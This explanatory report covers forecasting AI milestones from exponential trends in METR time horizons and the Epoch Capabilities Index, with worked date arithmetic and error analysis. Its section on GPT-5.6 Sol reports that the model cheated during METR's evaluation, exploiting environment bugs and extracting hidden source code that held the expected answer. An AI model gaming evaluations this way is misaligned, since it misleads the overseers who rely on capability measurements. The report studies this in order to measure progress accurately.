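# Forecasting when AI milestones will arrive from exponential trends

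## How is a date read off an exponential trend?

To predict when an AI milestone will arrive, forecasters take a measure of AI capability that has grown at a steady rate for years, extend its curve forward, and note the date when it reaches a value that matters. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore did something similar for computer chips when he noticed that manufacturers were packing about twice as many components into the same space each year and expected this to continue. His observation, now known as Moore's Law, stayed true for over half a century, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. The same article describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors poring over a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, for signs that AI progress is speeding up or tapering off.

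A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Something that starts at 1 hour and doubles every four months reaches 8 hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three. On an ordinary chart, the curve stays near the bottom for the first two years and rises steeply in the third. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 1 and 2 are as far apart as 100 and 200, and the same data fall on a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The base-2 logarithm, written log₂, counts doublings, so log₂ 8 is 3 because three doublings turn 1 into 8.

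Forecasters most often extrapolate two measures of AI capability. METR's time horizon is measured in minutes and hours and grows exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is measured in points and grows linearly, which is roughly equivalent to exponential growth in time horizon.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures how difficult a task the AI can complete, not how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

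*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method. It starts with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, the shortest of which take a person about a second. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, a nine-minute task is to find a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

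METR measured how long tasks take by timing hired professionals, who had about five years' experience on average. The paper draws on more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would the ordinary average. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no usable human time. The professionals were new to the tasks, so METR advises thinking of a "two-hour task" as one that takes a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours. Someone who already knew the project would usually need less time.

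Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to that decline:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. For each model, the fit estimates h and β, which measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Success rates can still vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model whose horizon METR first estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and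 had mixed results on the rest.

To find the trend, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long, or nearly twelve doublings in about six years. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The choice of a 50% success rate hardly affects this slope. At 80%, the horizons are four to six times shorter, but they double every 204 days.

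METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January with a larger suite of 228 tasks, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the next month, is about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports the interval for this estimate as 5 to 66 hours.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Source |
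|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes (74–201) | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes (117–480) | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes (170–729) | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5–66) | Lee |

The January values have shifted a little since, because METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026.

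Published doubling times vary with the models included in the fit, and fits that start later give shorter doubling times. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives seven months for the whole period, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024".

| Doubling time | Model releases in the fit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (166–240) | 2019 to early 2025 | Kwa and colleagues |
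| 196 days | 2019 to late 2025 | METR, January 2026 |
| 131 days (107–161) | 2023 to late 2025 | METR, January 2026 |
| 89 days | 2024 to late 2025 | METR, January 2026 |
| about 4 months | 2024, stated tentatively | METR, July 2025 |

Anyone who extends the curve has to choose a fitting period. Long fits average over a period that may no longer resemble the present, and short ones rest on few models. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it contained only seven models. News coverage tends to omit the fitting period. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original chart, whose headline figure was seven months.

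Doublings of the time horizon need not all be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the quick progress after GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, may have come from the range where difficulty barely rises.

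METR has also had trouble measuring the longest time horizons. In May 2026 it added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its page with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's next round of evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR's staff, for example, thought none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them were useful.

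### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the *Epoch Capabilities Index* to combine many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one scale. It did this because any one benchmark is informative only for a short while. Early models all score near zero on a hard mathematics test, and recent ones all score near the top on an easy test of common sense, so neither test can measure all the progress from early models to recent ones.

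Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that each score follows from

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. No model has taken every test, but the sets of tests overlap, and the overlaps let the computer find the values of C and D that best reproduce all the scores at once. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of one old benchmark, and Epoch rescales the numbers again for the public index. Only differences in points carry information, and a score twice as high does not mean a model twice as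 capable.

On the paper's scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The best models have gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Their scores rise in a straight line over time, even though the fit used no dates.

One measure of AI progress can grow linearly while another grows exponentially. The two formulas above have the same shape, with capability C in place of METR's log h. A steady gain in C should therefore correspond to a steady gain in the logarithm of the horizon, which is exponential growth in the horizon. Ho and colleagues checked this against METR's data and found that the horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69 × C − 4.58). This relation accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The horizon doubles with each gain of about 0.19 units in C, which takes just over four months at 0.55 units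 a year. The paper's main text gives around five months, although the calculation in its footnote gives four. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb for the public index of about five ECI points per doubling of the 80% horizon.

The agreement is some reassurance that the four-month figure does not come only from METR's choice of tasks, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Ho and colleagues calibrated the conversion on METR's horizons. More recently, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. This result covers only Anthropic's models, and Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with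 its rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative.

### From the line to a date

With a current value, a doubling time and a milestone threshold (the value that is taken to mean the milestone has arrived), the date follows from school algebra. After a time s, a quantity with doubling time T has multiplied by 2 to the power s/T. Setting the result equal to the threshold and solving for s gives

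**crossing date = today + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current value)**

"Today" here means the date of the current value, which for a time horizon is the model's release date. The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, and multiplying it by the doubling time in months gives the months remaining.

For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and the threshold could be 167 hours, or one working month. Kwa and colleagues chose this threshold partly because new employees finish onboarding and start producing value after about a month. Dividing 167 by 12 gives 13.9, and log₂ 13.9 is 3.8. At four months per doubling, 3.8 doublings take a little over 15 months, which puts the crossing date in May 2027. This example illustrates the arithmetic and should not be read as a forecast. It takes the 12 hours at face value, assumes that the four-month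 pace continues, and concerns METR's kind of task at a 50% success rate.

It also starts from a single model, whereas forecasters often start from the fitted line. For example, starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, the formula with a 207-day doubling time gives December 2028 for the one-month horizon. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029, about half a year later, largely because o3 was above their line. Claude Opus 4.6 was also above the earlier trend, so a forecaster who starts from that model assumes that its lead over the trend was real and will last.

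The formula can also be used to predict the value on a given date. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast made when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. A little under two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the forecaster raised the median guess to 24 in case the recent, faster pace was the true one. The ECI calculation doesn't need a logarithm. The wait in years is the number of remaining points divided by the points gained per year. Ho and colleagues extended their line in this way to about 4.4 units in October 2028, a further gain of roughly three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

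Every fit in the table of doubling times slopes upward, and in the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It is therefore reasonable to be very confident that horizons will be longer in a year than they are now. The date when they pass 167 hours is less certain. Reaching 167 hours from 12 hours takes 3.8 doublings, which is about 11 months at 89 days per doubling and nearly 26 months at 207 days. Two people who both use METR's published numbers can therefore disagree by more than a year, with one putting the milestone in January 2027 and the other in the spring of 2028.

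## How far do errors in the level and the growth rate move the date?

Even if AI capability keeps growing exponentially, a forecast crossing date can be wrong because forecasters may have mismeasured the current level or misjudged the growth rate, or because progress may temporarily be faster or slower than average. The formula for the crossing date gives the number of months of error that each of these causes.

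### Errors in the level

Suppose a model's true time horizon is k times the measured one. The model is then log₂ k doublings further along than the forecaster thinks, and the milestone will arrive earlier by

**shift in date = doubling time × log₂ k**

If the true horizon is k times shorter than estimated, the milestone arrives log₂(k) doubling times later, however far away it is. For example, a horizon half as long as estimated delays the milestone by one doubling time.

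METR's researchers have pointed out that even a tenfold error in their measurements would change the arrival date by only about two years. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at the seven-month doubling time they had found. The same error moves the date less if the trend is faster, by about 13 months at a doubling time of four months and by less than 10 months at 89 days.

METR reports that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and they are wider for recent models. METR computes them by repeatedly drawing a random sample of its task families, tasks and attempts, refitting the horizon each time, and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The range is wide for the best models because few tasks are hard enough to test them. METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, raising the number of tasks that take a person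 eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 shrank from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes, or from 3.5 doublings wide to 2.1.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a span of 3.7 doublings. The earlier example started from this model's 12 hours and put the one-month horizon in May 2027. Starting from 66 hours gives July 2026, which has already passed, and starting from 5 hours gives October 2027.

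These intervals mostly reflect which tasks happen to be in the suite. METR also examined how much the horizons depend on how researchers analyse the results, and ErnestScribbler examined the human completion times. The table converts their findings into months, assuming the horizon doubles every four months.

| Source of error | Effect on recent models' 50% horizon | Shift in date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
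| Choice of tasks | often a factor of 2 either way | 4 months either way | METR |
| Shape of the success curve | up to 35% lower | up to 2.5 months later | METR |
| Leaving out public tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 3 months later | METR |
| Noise in task lengths | about 30% lower (0–60%) | 2 months later (0–5) | METR |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | 1.4–2.2 months earlier | ErnestScribbler |
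| All human times too long or too short | a factor of 2.3 either way | 5 months either way | ErnestScribbler |

The second row arises because failures on easy tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon. AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the logistic curve flattens to fit those failures. With few long tasks to constrain the other end, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR tested this by treating Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

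Noise in the task lengths also tends to make the best models look better. About 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses come within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks it lists as longest. Correcting for this noise and also leaving out the public tasks reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, which makes the date nearly five months later. The correction is very uncertain, and the reduced horizon is still inside the published interval.

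### The GPT-5.6 Sol scoring problem

The largest disagreement about a level so far was over how to score a model. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

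METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Counting the same attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months at four months per doubling. The trend puts the one-month horizon around October 2027 if cheating counts as failure, and in November 2026 if cheating attempts are discarded. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed it.

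METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge a doubtful measurement, but because the judgment relied on the trend, the 11.3-hour figure isn't independent evidence that the trend is continuing.

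### Errors in the growth rate

An error in the doubling time shifts the date by that error multiplied by the number of doublings remaining, so the shift is larger for more distant milestones. The next table applies four of METR's published doubling times to the 3.8 doublings between Claude Opus 4.6 and the one-month horizon, treating "about 4 months" as 122 days. The last column shows a milestone ten doublings away.

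| Doubling time | Wait for 3.8 doublings | Crossing date | Wait for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 | 2.4 years |
| 122 days | 15 months | May 2027 | 3.3 years |
| 131 days | 16 months | June 2027 | 3.6 years |
| 207 days | 26 months | April 2028 | 5.7 years |

For the farther milestone, the fastest and slowest rates are more than three years apart.

Which error matters more therefore depends on how far away the milestone is. The 207-day doubling time from Kwa and colleagues is uncertain by roughly 19% either way. Over 3.8 doublings, that adds up to about 0.7 of a doubling, which is less than the one doubling caused by a factor-of-two error in the level. The two errors are equal at a little over five doublings, and beyond that the growth rate matters more. This comparison assumes the 19% is right, but the four rates in the table differ by much more because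 they come from different fitting periods.

An error that affects every model equally doesn't change the growth rate. For instance, if METR's tasks happen to be easy for AI, all the horizons are too long by a similar factor, so the line moves up without getting steeper. This is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

Errors that differ between old and new models change the estimated growth rate. When METR moved to its larger task suite, its time horizon estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131, which brings a milestone 3.8 doublings away forward by more than four months. The models' abilities had not changed, and METR attributes the difference to a slightly different mix of task difficulty.

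A more extreme case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days on it, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models released in 2024. They suspect that the people who estimated how long the SWE-bench problems take underestimated the easiest ones. This would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth since then appear too fast.

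METR's own long tasks could have a similar problem. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 times are estimates. If those estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler also suggests that the people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, but couldn't test this without more data from METR.

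The growth rate may also have changed recently. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the speed-up it found at Anthropic could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A milestone 18 months away at the old rate would be 14 months away at 1.3 times that rate and 6 months away at 3 times.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the combined effect of such errors on the date of the one-month horizon. For each source of error, they randomly altered their data 10,000 times and recorded the date each altered dataset implied. In some versions they resampled the tasks, attempts or models. In others they varied the curve-fit settings, or multiplied each task's length by a random factor as large as the typical differences between people.

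The 80% interval for the date was only about two years wide because hardly any of the altered datasets had a doubling time much longer than eight months. Fitting only models from 2024 and 2025 moved about half of the probability into late 2026 and 2027, so the choice of fitting period mattered about as much as the whole width of the interval. The exercise left out future changes in the trend and whether results on METR's tasks carry over to real work. Kwa and colleagues say these two account for most of their uncertainty.

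### Why the late tail is longer

If L is the number of doublings remaining and μ is the number of doublings per year, the wait is L/μ years. Dividing the growth rate by some factor therefore delays the date more than multiplying it by the same factor brings the date forward. With 10 doublings left at 3 a year, the wait is 3.3 years. Halving the rate moves the date 3.3 years later, while doubling it moves the date only 1.7 years earlier.

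A common shortcut for the uncertainty of a ratio is the delta method, which treats the ratio as if it were a straight line close to the best estimate. If L has standard error a and μ has standard error b, and the two errors are independent, then

standard error of the wait ≈ (L/μ) × √((a/L)² + (b/μ)²)

If the 95% intervals are 10 ± 1 for L and 3 ± 1 for μ, the delta method gives an interval of 2.2 to 4.5 years for the wait. This interval is symmetric around 3.3 years, and both endpoints are too early.

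Fieller's interval, which takes its name from the British statistician Edgar Fieller, avoids the straight-line approximation. At the true waiting time s, the quantity L − μs is exactly zero, because μs doublings will have happened by then. The forecaster therefore tries every possible s and keeps those for which the estimate of L − μs is within 1.96 standard errors of zero:

(L − μs)² ≤ 1.96² × (a² + b²s²)

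With the same numbers, this gives 2.5 to 5.0 years. The late end is now 1.7 years from the central estimate and the early end 0.9. Nearly all of the width comes from the growth rate, since the interval would still be 2.5 to 5 years if L were known exactly.

If the interval for the growth rate includes zero, Fieller's interval for the milestone has no latest date, because the data can't rule out that the milestone never arrives. METR's growth-rate estimates are far from including zero, but the shortest fits use only two years of data, so their date intervals have long late tails.

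Kwa and colleagues' introduction gives a lopsided range, from mid-2028 to mid-2031, with a central estimate of mid-2029, but their discussion section gives mid-2030 as the end of the range.

### Random variation in progress

Even a forecaster who knew the current level and the average growth rate exactly could not predict the exact date, because progress is uneven. One lab may find a better training method a few months early, or a large training run may disappoint. A simple model of this is a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of capability grows each year by μ doublings plus a random surprise with mean zero and a standard deviation of σ doublings.

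The time at which such a walk first reaches a threshold is called its first-passage time. If the steps are small and frequent, first-passage times follow a distribution known as the inverse Gaussian, with

mean = L/μ and variance = Lσ²/μ³

The mean is the same as the wait in the ordinary crossing-date formula. Over L/μ years, the surprises build up a variance of σ² × L/μ in squared doublings, and dividing by μ² converts this to the variance of the wait in squared years.

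With L = 10, μ = 3 and σ = 1, the mean is 3.3 years and the standard deviation is 0.6 years. A σ of 1 is about right for METR's data. Fitting this model to the horizons of GPT-4, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 gives a σ of roughly 0.9, although five data points are too few to estimate it well and some of their scatter is measurement error.

If the average rate itself is unknown and could be anywhere from 2 to 4 doublings a year, the wait is anywhere from 2.5 to 5 years, even without random variation. Treating every rate in that range as equally likely gives a standard deviation of 0.7 years, only slightly more than the 0.6 years from random variation. At 20 doublings the difference is much larger, 1.4 years against 0.9. Random variations partly cancel out over time, so their effect grows with the square root of the distance, while the effect of an error in the average rate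 grows in proportion to the distance.

### Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested whether a random walk with drift predicts the size of forecasting errors in real technologies. The paper used yearly costs for 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 that had become significantly cheaper. Their costs fell at rates ranging from about 39% a year for transistors to about 2% for milk, with solar panels at about 10%.

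Their model is

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. (For costs, improvement means a negative μ.) This differs from fitting a straight line through the data, as METR does. Around a fixed line, a good year is temporary and the next observation is expected to be back near the line. In a random walk, the gain is permanent and the next forecast starts from the new position. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

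This affects whether a forecast should start from the latest AI model or from the fitted line. If AI progress behaves like these technologies, a lead over the trend should mostly last, which favours starting from the latest model. The argument is weaker for time horizons than for costs, because part of any model's lead may be measurement error, which will not carry over to later models.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond estimated μ from the last m yearly changes and extended it from the latest cost. The error of such a forecast has two parts:

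error = τ × (true μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The shocks contribute a variance of τK². The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². The mean squared error is therefore

**K² × (τ + τ²/m)**

The first term comes from the noise and the second from not knowing the drift. Forecasters also have to estimate K from the same m changes, so the full formula, in units of the estimated K², has an extra factor of (m−1)/(m−3). This factor is 2 when m is 5 and close to 1 for long records.

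The two terms are equal when τ = m, meaning the forecast covers as many years as the observed changes. For longer forecasts, the drift term is larger. With five years of changes and a 20-year forecast, the noise term is 20 and the drift term is 80.

The noise term is equivalent to the first-passage variance. Dividing τK² by μ² converts it into squared years, and substituting L/μ for τ gives LK²/μ³. The drift term converts the same way, so the formula can be applied to a date. For an AI milestone ten doublings away, with μ = 3 and σ = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.7 years with a seven-year record and about 1.0 years with a two-year record. Including more AI models from the same two years doesn't help under this formula, because the estimated drift depends only on the first and last points. This is a reason not to rely only on the trend since 2024, unless the growth rate really did change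 then.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, making each forecast from only the data available at a past date and comparing it with what happened. With m set to 5, they made 6,391 of these forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with τ as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size.

The cause seemed to be that good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next:

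y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ × v(t−1)

Here v is the new shock and θ is the share of last year's shock that carries over. A θ of 0.63, chosen to match the errors, reproduced them well, but the average θ estimated from the individual technologies was only about 0.25. The same correction would widen the AI intervals above if shocks to AI progress also carry over from year to year.

Fitting to more past data steadily reduced the forecast errors, up to the longest record tested in detail, 16 yearly changes. Forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but over longer periods progress was slightly slower than predicted.

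These results may not transfer well to AI. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that improved over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones would, so the hindcasts probably understate the risk of a trend stopping. Technologies that improved faster were also noisier, and a time horizon that doubles three times a year grows about two and a half times as fast on a logarithmic scale as DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data.

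Farmer and Lafond then applied the method to solar panels, using 33 yearly changes up to 2013, when panels cost $0.82 per watt. The average change in the logarithm of the cost was −0.10 a year, and K was 0.15. They predicted that prices would probably keep falling by about 10% a year, with a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their formula gives a median price for 2030 of about $0.15 per watt, with a 95% interval from about $0.02 to a little over $1.

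They also worked out when solar panels would become cheaper than a hypothetical competitor that cost a third as much in 2013 and wasn't getting cheaper on average. The trend lines cross after about 11 years, in 2024. If the competitor's price stays constant, the formula gives a 10% chance that solar is cheaper by 2018, 50% by 2024, 78% by 2033 and 89% by 2043. The 10% point is six years before the median, and the 90% point is about twenty years after it.

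## Can the data tell an exponential from a curve that bends?

The calculations so far assume that the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant average rate. Growth could instead be superexponential, with each doubling tending to take less time than the last, or it could follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first but levels off at a ceiling. METR's data fit all of these shapes about equally well. The shapes give dates for distant milestones that differ by years, and some S-curves never reach those milestones.

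### Why the curves look alike at first

Suppose a forecaster has two years of data, during which growth sped up steadily from 2.5 to 3.5 doublings a year. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line rising by 3 doublings a year can stay within an eighth of a doubling, or 9%, of the true curve throughout. METR's measurements are typically uncertain by a factor of two, so the forecaster would have no reason to reject the line. If growth kept speeding up at the same rate, the true horizon four years after the data end would be about 70 times as long as the line predicts, because the gap grows roughly with the square of the time since the middle of the record. If growth had instead slowed from 3.5 to 2.5 doublings a year and kept slowing, a line with the same slope would fit just as well, and its prediction would be about 70 times too high.

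The standard S-curve is the logistic curve:

H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, when the curve is steepest on an ordinary chart. Long before t₀, the curve is almost exactly the exponential K × e^(r(t − t₀)). When the horizon reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is 10% below that exponential. At the inflection point the horizon is K/2 and the exponential is K, so the S-curve is one doubling behind. This gap is about the size of METR's usual measurement error, yet by then the horizon has only one doubling left before it reaches the ceiling.

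### Four curves fitted to METR's data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is a Bayesian reanalysis of the results from METR's larger task suite. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and uses the data to work out how probable each value is. The reanalysis borrows a formula that educational testers have used since the 1960s to score exams:

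p(success) = σ(a × (θ − b))

This formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI. Here θ is the AI model's ability, b is the difficulty of a single task, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. METR's formula treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. In the reanalysis, difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time humans take, but each task can be easier or harder than the average task of its length.

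The author then modeled ability as a function of the model's release date and tried four functions. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic curve means superexponential growth, a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve has a ceiling. The author scored each curve on how well it predicted results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, which the author considers too little to tell which curve is better. The table shows when each curve reaches two milestones at 50% success, with 95% intervals.

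| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

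Choosing the quadratic curve over the exponential moves the forecast date for the one-month horizon 10 months earlier and the date for the 125-year horizon 31 months earlier. The quadratic curve's mean date for the 125-year horizon falls a year and a half before the exponential's interval begins, so reporting only the exponential's interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Each curve's own interval is also too narrow, because it was calculated as if the human completion times were known exactly.

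The exponential trend reaches the one-month horizon 16 months later than the May 2027 date calculated earlier from Claude Opus 4.6. The doubling time in the reanalysis is 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), close to the four months used in that calculation, so most of the difference must come from the starting level or from how many working hours count as a month.

The data give a hint about the shape. The power law could have bent either way, and the fitted curve bends upwards, so within that family of curves the data don't support slowing growth. Fitting a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date hardly changed the range of dates assumed at the start, so the data contain almost no information about when that date would be.

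In the comments, a METR researcher replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the four curves would probably fit the whole record badly. The researcher guessed that the exponential and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. The author refitted all four curves to the longer record and again found almost no difference in their scores. However, the longer record has a visible kink in 2024 that no single smooth curve follows well. If growth changed once, from a slower exponential to a faster one, a forecaster who fits one smooth curve through both parts will mistake a single increase in the growth rate for continuing acceleration.

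METR staff objected more strongly to another claim in the reanalysis, that METR overstates the horizon at 80% success by about a factor of ten. The author distinguished between defining the horizon by a task of typical difficulty for its length and defining it by a random task of that length. At 80% success, the second definition gives much shorter horizons because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For the newest model in the comparison, the reanalysis gave a horizon of about 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 minutes by the second, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes.

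The METR researcher replied that METR's curve includes every attempt at tasks of a given length, both hard and easy, so it comes closer to the random-task definition. The author accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis came out so low because it mixed tasks that people had completed with tasks whose times METR had only estimated.

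How much the choice of definition shifts a date depends on the curve. Switching to random tasks delays the one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months on the exponential, from February 2029 to October 2030. On the quadratic curve the delay is only 11 months, because doublings are faster by then.

### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. METR had tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and co-authors fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point already in the past, on 6 June 2025.

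Ge and colleagues' logistic curve fits better than METR's exponential partly because of how they measured the fit. They minimised the squared error in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Measured in minutes, an error of an hour on a recent model counts far more than a tenfold error on GPT-2's 2 seconds, so the newest few models largely determine the curve. By this measure the logistic curve has an error of 27 and the exponential 340, but METR did not fit its curve to minimise it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

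They also propose an explanation for why a plateau might follow such steady growth. In their second model, a language model's horizon is the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what the model can do without step-by-step reasoning, and "reasoning" is the contribution of training it to reason, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve. Reasoning is still growing quickly when base capability begins to level off, so their product can look like one continuous exponential. The fit puts the inflection point for base capability on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. After that, growth would continue only with another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues say they can't tell from the data whether one will come.

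The same paper proves that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially and then levels off after the last inflection point. But in the version covered by the proof, growth slows at each inflection point, so doubling times should lengthen well before the plateau. METR's doubling times have instead shortened since 2024. The fitted model can reproduce this because it counts reasoning only for AI models trained to use it, which adds to the horizon's growth from late 2024.

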